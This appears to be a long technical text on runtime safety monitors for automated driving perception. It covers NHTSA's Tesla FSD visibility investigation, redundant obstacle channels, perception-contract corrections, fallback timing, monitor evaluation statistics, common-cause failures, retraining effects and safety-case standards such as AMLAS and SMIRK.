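The second stage, called an engineering analysis, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related, and it has concerns about both the original and updated software. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, moving to this stage means the agency has found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant. The move is not a finding that the cars have a defect.

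NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, is useful to anyone designing a visibility monitor because it lists what an investigator wants to know. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, it asks how long the system takes

- from the first appearance of the obscured view to recognizing it
- from recognizing it to deciding whether to stay engaged
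- from first detecting it to alerting the driver
- from the alert to disengaging.

These times determine whether a correct alarm is useful. Suppose a monitor takes 2 s to recognize a fog bank and 0.5 s to alert the driver, who then takes 2 s to respond. At 100 km/h, the car travels 125 m before the driver brakes. If a vehicle were standing 100 m inside the fog, the alarm would come too late for the driver to brake before reaching it, even if the monitor recognized every fog bank.

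In the letter, NHTSA also asks which conditions the software cannot recognize, how far the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how often two versions of the software were right and wrong. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any tests of the change's effect on drivers. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

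NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the rate of missed detections. If Tesla made the software less sensitive so that cars would not slow for harmless glare, the same change could have delayed alarms in dangerous glare.

Tesla had to answer most of the letter by August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on false braking and on the individual crashes. There appears to have been no recall yet. The public may not learn much from the answers, since Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were redacted pages or requests for redaction.

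Tesla says its cameras now use "direct photon-counting", which it claims eliminates the effect of glare. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for test results and to identify the cars and software versions that have this capability. Better processing of the camera's signal could reduce the problem of glare, but it would not help with fog or dust, which hide the vehicle ahead. NHTSA also wants the background to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

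### A separate obstacle channel

A second sensor can provide information missing from the image. To keep it independent, its software should be able to raise an alarm without confirmation from the camera.

In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should establish only whether an object is present. A car has to avoid an overturned trailer whether or not its software can classify it. But a learned detector usually decides whether an object is present together with what it is, so uncertainty about the class can make the detector discard the object.

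One design divides the software into two layers. The mission layer does the driving and may use any neural network. The safety layer contains only software that engineers can verify by analysis. It detects obstacles in lidar data with Depth Clustering, an algorithm that groups neighboring laser returns by their geometry and needs no training. If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned detector missed, it can override the mission layer and brake. It also reports the error so that the mission layer can correct its representation of the road.

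The safety layer comes with a list of its guarantees and a list of the conditions they depend on. A fault handler monitors those conditions. If a condition no longer holds, the handler must try to restore it or respond to the loss of protection. The safety layer and the mission software run on separate computers, separate processor cores or isolated parts of one computer, so a crash in the mission software cannot stop the monitor.

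Bansal and colleagues compare this with the older Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one when the system approaches an unsafe state. Aircraft use such controllers for stability. A backup that could drive a self-driving car on its own would need almost as much software as the original system. The safety layer in the new design only has to bring the car to a safe state, which is easier still for ACC because a car following another in its lane can usually become safe by slowing down.

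They tested the design in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and report predictable, safe behavior within the stated limits. Those limits matter on a motorway because a lidar with 0.2 degrees between scan lines puts about seven lines on a 1.5 m high car at 62 m but only three at 143 m. Three lines may be too few to separate a car from the road surface, so this channel suits emergency braking better than comfortable braking by ACC. Fog could also impair both channels at once, so the team has to test the detector and the monitor in the same conditions.

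Because the safety layer responds to missed obstacles, it may brake for one that the planned path would have avoided. An alternative called certified control checks the proposed action against the sensor data and intervenes only if the action is unsafe, which avoids some unnecessary braking. However, it can check an action only after the planner has proposed it, while the safety layer works in parallel and can report a missed obstacle earlier.

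Radar costs less than lidar and works in fog, but if the camera has to confirm every stationary echo, the radar can't catch the stopped cars that the camera misses. Suppose the camera misses a stopped car in 5 percent of approaches and the radar in 10 percent, independently. If braking requires both sensors to detect the car, the system misses it in 14.5 percent of approaches, more than with either sensor alone. If one sensor is enough, the system misses the car in only 0.5 percent of approaches, but it also brakes for either sensor's false detections.

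The system could brake hard when both sensors detect an obstacle and slow down gently when only the radar does, which limits the harm if the obstacle is really a bridge. This is a compromise between requiring both sensors, as Ford did, and braking fully for every radar echo.

### Correcting the detector's estimate

Miao and colleagues use a monitor that corrects the detector's estimate continuously, without needing an alarm to trigger it. The correction is based on a record of the detector's past errors, not on the image or another sensor.

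The method starts from a perception contract, the kind of bound introduced with the detector's requirements. For each true state x, the contract gives a set M(x) of permitted outputs. Conformance means that the detector's output lies in M(x) for every state and all weather conditions covered. Correctness means that a controller receiving any output in M(x) keeps the car within a set R of states from which it can remain safe.

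Engineers can check a contract in simulation, where they know the true state. A moving car knows only the detector's output, y. The correction therefore uses the preimage of the contract, which is the set of all states that could have produced this output:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y lies in M(x)

For example, suppose the detector reports a stopped vehicle at 80 m and, given its past errors, the true distance could be anywhere from 66 to 84 m. These distances make up the preimage. The program selects the riskiest plausible state, 66 m, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were there. An emergency-braking system that triggers at 70 m would brake at once. If the vehicle is really at 80 m, the system brakes 10 m too early.

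The program generally searches for the riskiest state only within R, because outside R there may be no safe action. It calculates risk from how close the car is to hitting the lead vehicle, leaving the lane or turning sideways.

By the theorem, the corrected system never leaves R if the car starts in R and the detector conforms to the contract. The proof begins with conformance, which guarantees that the true state is among the plausible ones. The program therefore picks a state at least as risky as the true one, and the controller chooses an action that is safe in that state. By assumption, an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one, so the chosen action is safe in the true state. The same reasoning then applies to the next frame.

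That assumption about risk is reasonable for distance. Braking hard enough for a vehicle at 66 m is also enough for one at 80 m, as long as nobody is close behind. The assumption is harder to satisfy for steering. If the riskiest plausible position is at the left edge of the lane, the controller steers right, which could take the car out of the lane if it is actually near the right edge.

A missed vehicle is even harder to handle. If the detector sometimes draws no box around a car 70 m ahead, the preimage of an empty list has to include both an empty road and a car at 70 m. The riskiest plausible state for an empty list is then a car at 70 m, so the system would brake on every empty road. To make the car usable, the contract has to state that the detector never misses a vehicle within a certain distance. If the detector does miss one within that distance, it violates conformance and the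 guarantee no longer applies.

### The 54 scenarios

To test the method, Miao and colleagues simulated a car following a lead vehicle in CARLA. A YOLOv8n network found the vehicle and a network called LaneNet found the lane. They combined three roads (a left bend, a right bend and a straight), six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, giving 54 scenarios, all with the same speed controller.

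They trained a Bayesian neural network to produce the preimage instead of deriving it from a contract. The network's weights are random, so repeated calculations with the same input give a range of answers, which served as the set of plausible states. The data consisted of about 5,000 pairs of true states and detector outputs from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. They used 80 percent of the pairs for training.

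With perfect perception, all 54 scenarios ended safely. With the two networks, only the 9 clear-weather scenarios did. With the correction, those 9 still ended safely, as did 33 of the other 45 (73 percent).

The results differed greatly between the steering controllers.

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios with the detector alone | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point ahead on the path | 15 | 6 |
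| Stanley, which corrects the car's heading and its offset from the path | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

The speed controller and the networks were the same in all three rows, so the difference must come from the steering. The correction also worked in 13 of 15 unsafe scenarios on the straight road but in only 8 of 15 in the left bend. The study counts both collisions and lane departures as unsafe, and this pattern suggests that many of the failures were lane departures. The 73 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many collisions with the lead vehicle the method would prevent.

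On new test data, the set of plausible states contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, but the theorem requires this in every frame. At 20 frames a second, an average of almost two frames a second would violate the condition, although violations probably cluster in difficult scenes. A violation in one frame need not cause a crash, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover a system that violates its condition.

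Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 scenarios that the correction did not recover, found such violations in all of them, and attributed the failures to them. This is plausible, but if the theorem is correct and its other assumptions held, every failure must contain at least one violation, so finding them does not show in detail what went wrong. Comparing how often violations occurred in these scenarios and in the 33 recovered ones would be more informative.

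The correction prevented failures without simply stopping the car. In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8 percent longer on average than with perfect perception. It also took 2.6 percent longer in the 9 clear-weather scenarios, where the correction had no failures to prevent.

However, average completion time is a weak measure of false braking. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes falsely at 8 m/s² to 50 km/h and then accelerates back at 1.5 m/s². It loses about 2.7 s, which adds 2.7 percent to the completion time of a 100 s run. That is about the same as the average increase in the study, yet a driver following closely could hit the car. A test of this method should therefore include a car behind and record the hardest unnecessary braking.

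The test conditions also limit what the results show about ordinary driving. Miao and colleagues deliberately chose five of the six weather types to be extreme conditions in which perception failed, so drivers should not expect the test's failure rate of 45 unsafe scenarios out of 54. A simulated depth camera supplied the distance to the lead vehicle. With a single real camera, the range of plausible distances would be wider, and the riskiest one would more often require braking.

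The method is still attractive for a system that cannot have a second sensor, because the added network is tiny by current standards, with three hidden layers of 32, 128 and 16 neurons. It is best at catching wrong distances and positions. A lidar or radar channel is better for catching vehicles that the detector misses entirely.

### Choosing a fallback by the time it needs

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time for the fallback. The table shows how far before a stopped vehicle the alarm must occur for a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop in time. It assumes a dry road and a handover time of 6 s, for a driver who has to put something down, look up and understand the situation. Easing off means slowing at 1 m/s², about as much as lifting off the accelerator.

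| Fallback | Distance at the alarm | TTC at the alarm | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard (0.5 s delay, then 8 m/s²) | 62 m | 2.2 s | Can cause a rear-end collision |
| Warn an attentive driver (1.5 s, then 8 m/s²) | 90 m | 3.2 s | Annoys the driver, who may ignore later warnings |
| Warn a driver who had looked away (2 s, then 8 m/s²) | 104 m | 3.7 s | The same |
| Brake as ACC does (up to 3.5 m/s², applied gradually) | 143 m | 5.1 s | Most following drivers can respond |
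| Hand over to a distracted driver (6 s, then 8 m/s²) | 215 m | 7.7 s | Gives up assistance without need |
| Ease off until the car stops (0.5 s, then 1 m/s²) | 400 m | 14.4 s | Slows traffic slightly |

Hard braking needs the least time, but it is also the most dangerous response to a false alarm. It should therefore require strong evidence of an obstacle at a known distance, which a lidar channel can provide but an out-of-distribution detector cannot. If a lidar channel first detects the stopped vehicle at 100 m and takes 0.3 s to confirm the detection, it raises the alarm at 92 m. That distance is enough for hard braking or an attentive driver, but not for a driver who had looked away or for ACC braking.

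When warned at 104 m, the driver who had looked away starts to brake 48 m from the vehicle, which is also where automatic braking reaches full force. The warning therefore does not stop the car any sooner than automatic braking would. It is still useful if automatic braking fails or if it gives the driver time to steer around the vehicle.

Slowing gently is a good response when the monitor has found only that the camera cannot see far, though it makes little sense once the system has detected a stopped vehicle ahead. Suppose fog reduces the detector's range to 100 m. An ACC limited to 3.5 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 80 km/h, before allowing for missed frames and range errors. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h shortens the emergency stop from 62 m to 42 m, but at 1 m/s² it takes 5.6 s and 139 m. The monitor therefore has to act early, ideally as the fog begins to thicken, and keep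 the speed down while visibility remains poor.

Handing control to the driver is often the weakest fallback in such conditions, although it is common in driver assistance. It is slow, and the driver may see no better through the fog than the camera does. It also fails if the driver misses the alert, which is the concern behind NHTSA's questions about the yellow color and the missing chime. A system should slow down while it asks the driver to take over, so that a late response does less harm.

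If nobody responds, the car eventually has to stop, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle that other drivers have to avoid. With only ACC and emergency braking, it cannot reach the hard shoulder by itself. But it can switch on its hazard lights and slow down gradually, which gives the traffic behind more time to respond than a sudden stop would.

Experience on the road gives some idea of how much unnecessary braking is tolerable. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the investigation because the problem had shown little hazard. It did so on July 2, the same day it sent Tesla the letter about degraded cameras. The decision suggests that unexpected slowing in that fleet rarely led to serious harm, but it does not justify adding a monitor that brakes at 8 m/s². A team could begin with the milder fallbacks,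 record how often each kind of alarm was justified, and let the monitor brake hard only for the kinds that prove reliable.

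## Testing the monitor and the car together

A monitor needs its own evidence because it can fail in ways that no test of the detector reveals. It may mostly catch harmless errors, raise alarms too late for the car to stop, or cause a collision by braking on a clear road. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, add that a monitor's test results hold only for the detector and operating conditions tested. A team therefore cannot reuse figures from a published study or from its own previous car.

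The most direct test runs the same scenarios with and without the monitor. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), comparing the runs shows what dangerous behavior the monitor prevented and when it intervened unnecessarily.

### What to measure

The detection rate is the share of dangerous failures for which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs in which it raises one. The warning time is the time from the alarm until the car would hit the other vehicle if it did not react.

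Guerin and colleagues measure the effect on the whole system. They give each run one score for safety and another for how well the car does its job, and average both over all runs:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

remaining hazard = safety with a perfect detector − safety with the monitor

loss of availability = performance without the monitor − performance with it

The safety gain and the remaining hazard add up to the hazard of the car without a monitor. For the correction that Miao and colleagues tested in 54 scenarios, the safety gain was 33 ÷ 54 = 0.61 and the remaining hazard was 12 ÷ 54 = 0.22.

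Suppose a team simulates 1,000 runs in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h. Without the monitor, the car collides in 20 runs. The monitor raises an alarm in 18 of these, but only 12 of the alarms come early enough to prevent the collision. It also raises an alarm in 49 of the 980 safe runs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, all alarms | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Detection rate, timely alarms only | 12 of 20 (60%) |
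| False-alarm rate | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Safety gain | 0.012 |
| Remaining hazard | 0.008 |
| Loss of availability, if each false alarm spoils a run | 0.049 |

To prevent a collision, an alarm that triggers hard braking has to come at least 62 m, or 2.2 s, before the stopped vehicle. An alarm at 50 m still cuts the impact speed from 100 to 50 km/h, but a safety score that treats all collisions alike doesn't reflect this reduction. The team can list such late alarms separately, with their impact speeds. Changing the fallback changes the deadline and therefore the timely detection rate.

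False alarms can cancel the gain. If 15 of the 49 false alarms caused a following car to hit the ego vehicle, the monitor would prevent 12 collisions and cause 15, for a safety gain of −0.003.

Adding monitors usually catches more errors but also rejects more good images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft landing by camera, the detector made errors on about 20 percent of the images. Several monitors together caught about half of these errors but rejected roughly three good images for every bad one, an availability cost of about 0.3.

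### Three recent tests

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) studies the hazard of a stopped car ahead. Its monitor predicts when a YOLOv5 detector will miss something, using fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. The rules depend on weather, road type, time of day and image properties such as brightness and contrast. Engineers can read the rules, which helps them specify the ODD.

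Salvi and colleagues scored the monitor on about 2,300 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, and compared it with other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |

These figures imply that only about 11 images contained a dangerous miss. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them and raised about 70 false alarms. Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that it increased safety more than the other monitors, but its real advantage was that it rarely interfered. They attribute the low gain to the ODD, which already excluded the worst conditions. That is plausible, but it also means the test contained too few dangerous misses to show whether the monitor works. The comparison is also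 flawed because gain and remaining hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor used with the same detector, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

The test used single images and involved no driving. In the assumed scenario, a crash follows only after the detector misses the car ahead 14 times in a row, nine times before the tracker loses it and five after. Single images cannot show whether such a run would occur, or whether an alarm would have left time to brake.

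Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor over time. Their framework, FAME, turns a written safety rule into a small program that checks a detector's output for silent failures, which are errors the detector makes without any sign that something is wrong. In the test, a YOLOv4 detector had to report every pedestrian within 30 m, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90 percent of frames.

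In 100 normal runs in CARLA, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of them. In the other two, the detector misclassified the pedestrian with high confidence, for example as a statue, and the rule did not cover that error.

A failure in this study means breaking the same rule the monitor checks, so a high detection rate is weaker evidence that the monitor works. Some failures were brief. In one run, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian on the sidewalk and the detector's confidence dropped for three frames. In another, the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames while the car drove into low sun, and the monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking that pedestrian.

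Yang and Wang did not test whether the car could brake after an alarm, nor did they report the number of false alarms in the 69 difficult runs where the detector satisfied the rule. A team could rewrite the rule for vehicles but would need a new confidence limit. With the 1,200-pixel focal length from the earlier example, a pedestrian at 30 m is 68 pixels high and a car at 70 m is only 26, so a limit of 0.8 might cause constant alarms.

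*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) did test braking, but without a camera. The simulated car, a tenth of full size, plans its path by solving an optimization problem at every step. Staying clear of each of the other vehicles is a constraint. The solution includes a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much effort the car uses to meet it. The alarm signal, called "dual stress", is a weighted sum of these multipliers.

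The stress signal depends on more than distance. In each of six pairs of simulated cut-ins, the car cutting in moved identically relative to the ego vehicle. The stress stayed at zero when the next lane was free but set off the alarm when a third car blocked that lane.

Chahine and colleagues set the stress alarm's threshold on 500 scenarios with six crossing cars, then tested the alarm on 2,000 new ones. They compared it with a set of 15 conventional detectors based on predicted clearance, TTC and required braking. Both the stress alarm and the conventional set could raise false alarms in at most 10 percent of the harmless tuning scenarios. An alarm counted only if it came at least 0.1 s before the last moment when braking could prevent the collision. Such a moment existed in 309 collisions.

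| Timely alarm | Collisions |
|---|---|
| From both | 128 |
| From dual stress only | 85 |
| From the conventional detectors only | 18 |
| From neither | 78 |

An alarm went off in all 78 collisions in the last row, but typically 0.05 s after the deadline. If late alarms counted, the combined detection rate would be 100 percent instead of 75 percent.

To check whether the timely alarms were useful, Chahine and colleagues repeated the 85 collisions that only dual stress had caught, this time braking fully from the alarm onwards. The car avoided 82 of them. They have not yet compared this with braking at times without an alarm, so they cannot say how much the alarm's timing contributed.

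For a car following a lead vehicle, the signal may add less. The paper's formula for braking straight ahead uses only the gap, the speed and the acceleration the car would otherwise choose, and conventional monitors already use the gap and speed. If the detector misses the lead vehicle, the optimization has no constraint for it and the stress stays at zero. Perception could also change the results greatly, since delaying the position data by 100 ms raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969.

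### How much 29 out of 31 proves

FAME's detection rate of 29 out of 31 is 93.5 percent, but it rests on few failures. The simplest margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), would put the upper limit at 102 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.935, n = 31 and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, this gives 0.887 ± 0.095, or about 79 to 98 percent. The monitor could therefore be missing between one failure in fifty and one in five. With ten times as many failures and the same share caught, the interval would narrow to about 90 to 96 percent.

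With no false alarms in 100 runs, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the false alarm rate per run. Yang and Wang give 3.6 percent because they use a two-sided interval. If each run covered 1 km, a rate of 3 percent would mean a false alarm about every 33 km. The requirements table allows one false emergency braking in 2.3 million km, so 100 runs are far too few to justify letting a monitor brake hard.

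Neither interval applies directly to real driving, because the difficult runs were designed to provoke failures and the normal runs came from a simulator.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose the detector and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 encounters with a stopped vehicle. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same encounter once in a million. But if a tenth of the detector's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, the probability that both fail is

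0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Making the monitor better at catching the other failures would hardly help, because the shared ones account for 99 percent of the total.

Testing cannot easily rule out that the monitor and the detector fail together. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the detector's failures, the team needs to collect about 3,000 such failures, and the monitor must catch them all. If the detector fails once per 1,000 encounters, this takes about 3 million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly. Testing the two separately saves effort only if the team has other grounds for assuming that their failures are independent.

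*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's method for a car that drives itself in traffic jams, gives an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar that miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, respectively. The car brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. If the sensors miss pedestrians independently, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters, and showing this takes a hundredth of the data needed to test the whole car. If fog blinded two of the sensors together in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail about ten times as often, but the 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a case.

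The detector and monitor can also fail together without any direct link between them. Suppose each fails in 10 percent of encounters in fog and 0.1 percent of other encounters, and fog makes up 1 percent of encounters. Even if their failures are independent within each condition, they fail together about 25 times as often as one would calculate by multiplying their overall failure rates. The team should therefore count joint failures separately for each condition.

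Engineers can start by listing everything that the detector and the monitor have in common, and then disturb each item on purpose.

| Shared cause | How it can affect both | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Hides the vehicle from the camera and scatters the lidar's light | Repeat one approach in thicker and thicker fog, and record where each channel first detects the vehicle |
| Glare | Overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar | Place the sun behind the stopped vehicle at several heights |
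| Common camera | A frozen picture of an empty road looks normal to the detector and to a monitor that checks images | Freeze or delay the picture during an approach |
| Common training data | If the labels omit a type of vehicle, the detector may learn to ignore it while the monitor finds it familiar | Use vehicles and recordings that neither has seen in training |

The glare in the table is a realistic concern even with two kinds of sensor. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports significantly more safety violations when strong light disturbed camera and lidar at the same time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns of frozen and delayed frames, and of calibration errors that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. Shared software, clocks and calibration therefore still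 need testing when a car has a second sensor.

The test results can also point to causes that nobody listed. For example, a detector might miss the vehicle in 100 of 10,000 approaches and a separate lidar channel in 200. If the misses were independent, both would miss it in about two approaches. If both miss it in 15, engineers should look for what those 15 have in common.

Where data are lacking, treating failures as independent is also an assumption, and a risk model can at least assume some dependence instead. In some of its experiments, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that the failure rate of the driving policy, including its monitors, is 100 to 1,000 times higher when perception has failed on the same hazard.

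### Testing again after an update

Retraining can make the driving software better and the monitor less useful. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed this in the CARLA simulator with a neural network that did all the driving and a lidar monitor that could brake. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios. They recorded each run without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

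The crash rate with the monitor equals the crash rate without it multiplied by the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent. The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

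After the additional training, the car crashed 26 percent less often without the monitor but 18 percent more often with it. The network had learned to avoid many crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. To keep the car as safe as before, the monitor would have had to prevent at least 66 percent of the remaining crashes.

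A team that tested only the new network and reused the monitor's old detection rate would have missed this. It would have underestimated the average crash rate across all traffic conditions by 39 percent.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists and do not claim to estimate how common it is. Their car was still crashing every few kilometres, and the replays excluded crashes caused by the monitor. Every version was also safer with the monitor than without it. The same effect could still occur with a learned detector. If retraining helps it detect ordinary vans that the lidar also detects well, most of its remaining misses may be distant or low vehicles that return few laser echoes.

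Retraining can also shift the confidence scores, so a limit such as FAME's 0.8 causes more or fewer alarms even if the detector finds the same vehicles. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends testing the updated software together with its monitor and fallback before each release. The team should rerun the old failures and also look for new ones, because a test set of only old failures cannot reveal new kinds of failure.

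Changes to the car can also make a monitor unsafe. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a safety monitor with outdated settings allowed collisions, mostly when the simulated vehicle was heavy or its brakes were weak. Updating the settings eliminated the collisions. At 100 km/h, a monitor set for braking at 8 m/s² may not sound its last alarm until the car is 62 m from a stopped vehicle. If a loaded car brakes at only 7 m/s², it needs 69 m to stop and hits the vehicle at about 35 km/h.

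### Searching for what the monitor misses

A search for collisions is an inefficient way to test a monitor, because it keeps returning to crashes that the monitor already predicts. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, search for the monitor's own errors instead. Their monitor is a small neural network that reads the messages between the perception, prediction, planning and control software of Apollo, and estimates whether a collision will happen within three seconds. The search repeats these steps:

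1. Run a scenario in simulation and calculate the monitor's average error, counting both missed dangers and false alarms.
2. Pick an earlier scenario. If the monitor did badly or unevenly in similar ones, change the scenario slightly. Otherwise, draw a completely new one.
3. After every 20 new scenarios, retrain the monitor and recalculate all the errors.

One of the two test settings is similar to the motorway example, with six other vehicles on a highway, cut-ins, and sudden braking by the lead vehicle. The other is an intersection. Cheng and colleagues gave three methods six hours each to collect new training data. They then retrained the monitor on each method's data and checked how many of the dangerous frames missed by the original monitor each retrained version could recognize.

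| Source of the new data | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 14% | 39% |
| Search for collisions | 13% | 30% |
| Search for the monitor's errors | 31% | 48% |

Searching for collisions was no better than random sampling, but searching for the monitor's errors more than doubled the result on the highway. The retrained monitor still missed over two-thirds of those highway frames.

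The monitor also raised too many false alarms to control the brakes. Cheng and colleagues set its threshold to allow false alarms in about 5 percent of safe frames, an average of one per second at 20 frames a second. Before the search, the monitor raised an alarm in all 25 highway runs that ended in a crash, but also in about 42 of the 50 safe ones. Its median warning time in the crashes was 4.2 s, longer than the 2.2 s the car needs. However, only the last three seconds before a crash were labeled dangerous, so more than half of the warnings began in frames labeled safe, and some may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

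In simulated approaches to the stopped vehicle at 100 km/h, a team could score each run by how late the alarm comes relative to the 62 m mark, and vary the light, weather and vehicle type to find conditions that delay the alarm further. The same kind of search, with an empty lane ahead and a car behind, would reveal dangerous false alarms. The final detection and false-alarm rates still have to come from separate, randomly drawn scenarios.

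## Writing the safety case and keeping it true in service

After testing, a team has a requirements table; results from recordings, simulation and the track; and separate figures for the monitor. A safety case connects these in a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. The team then has to keep that argument true through every software update.

### What the standards ask for

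Four documents cover different parts of the argument.

| Document | What the manufacturer has to show | Example for a stopped vehicle | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems do not create unreasonable risk | A failed chip cannot disable emergency braking unnoticed | 2018; third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | The system is safe enough when every part works as designed | Low sun does not make the detector miss a truck too often | 2022 |
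| ISO/PAS 8800 | The data, training and testing of a learned component support the car's safety requirements | The training images include enough stopped vehicles | 2024 |
| UL 4600 | The safety case is complete, and an independent assessor has checked it | The case covers a frozen camera image | Third edition, 2023 |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. ISO lists the new software part as a draft that its members are reviewing, so a safety case written today should name the edition it follows.

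ISO 21448 is the standard that covers vehicles the detector misses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's two kinds of testing. Verification tests the system in known dangerous scenarios, and validation looks for unknown ones. If too much risk remains after either, the team has to change the system and start again.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas of both standards to machine learning. UL 4600, a US standard, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. ACC and AEB are therefore outside its scope, but its list of topics makes a good checklist. None of the four documents sets a maximum miss rate or a number of test kilometres, so the manufacturer has to choose these values and justify them.

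### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of the safety case about a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a stop-sign detector.

1. Scoping. Engineers decide what the car needs from the detector, without yet choosing a network or a score. In the example, it must find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 m, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.
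2. Requirements. They translate these needs into measurable properties of the network. The example requires a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, and the same score in rain, fog and glare and for damaged or partly hidden signs.
3. Data. The team shows that its images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. It also sets aside verification data that the developers never see.
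4. Learning. Developers train many candidate networks and log the reason for each decision. From those that meet the requirements, they choose the best balance between misses and false detections.
5. Verification. Other people test the chosen network on deliberately difficult images. In the example, they thicken the fog until the mAP falls below 0.90, then check whether the car could meet fog that thick.
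6. Deployment. Engineers repeat the tests on the car's own computer, where a compressed version of the network may be less accurate, and plan how to monitor it in service.

Each stage produces documents and part of the safety argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad.

The second stage is the easiest to get wrong. A single mAP score replaces three separate requirements, but a detector can score 0.90 and still place a sign too far away. Paterson and colleagues say the team must show that the score guarantees the original requirements, but their example does not show this. The original requirements are also loose. At 20 frames a second, they allow almost 12 false detections a minute, and they set no limit on consecutive misses.

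The third stage can need more data than anyone can collect. The example requires images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage, and its categories allow up to 1,728 combinations.

Paterson and colleagues identify three open questions: how to define precise safety metrics for a network, how to justify the data criteria, and how to keep the evidence valid in service. They also stress that AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and recommend combining it with a standard for the whole system, such as ISO 21448.

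### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but a Swedish research project published one for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, including all 34 documents that AMLAS required at the time. It also released the system's code and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its ODD is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

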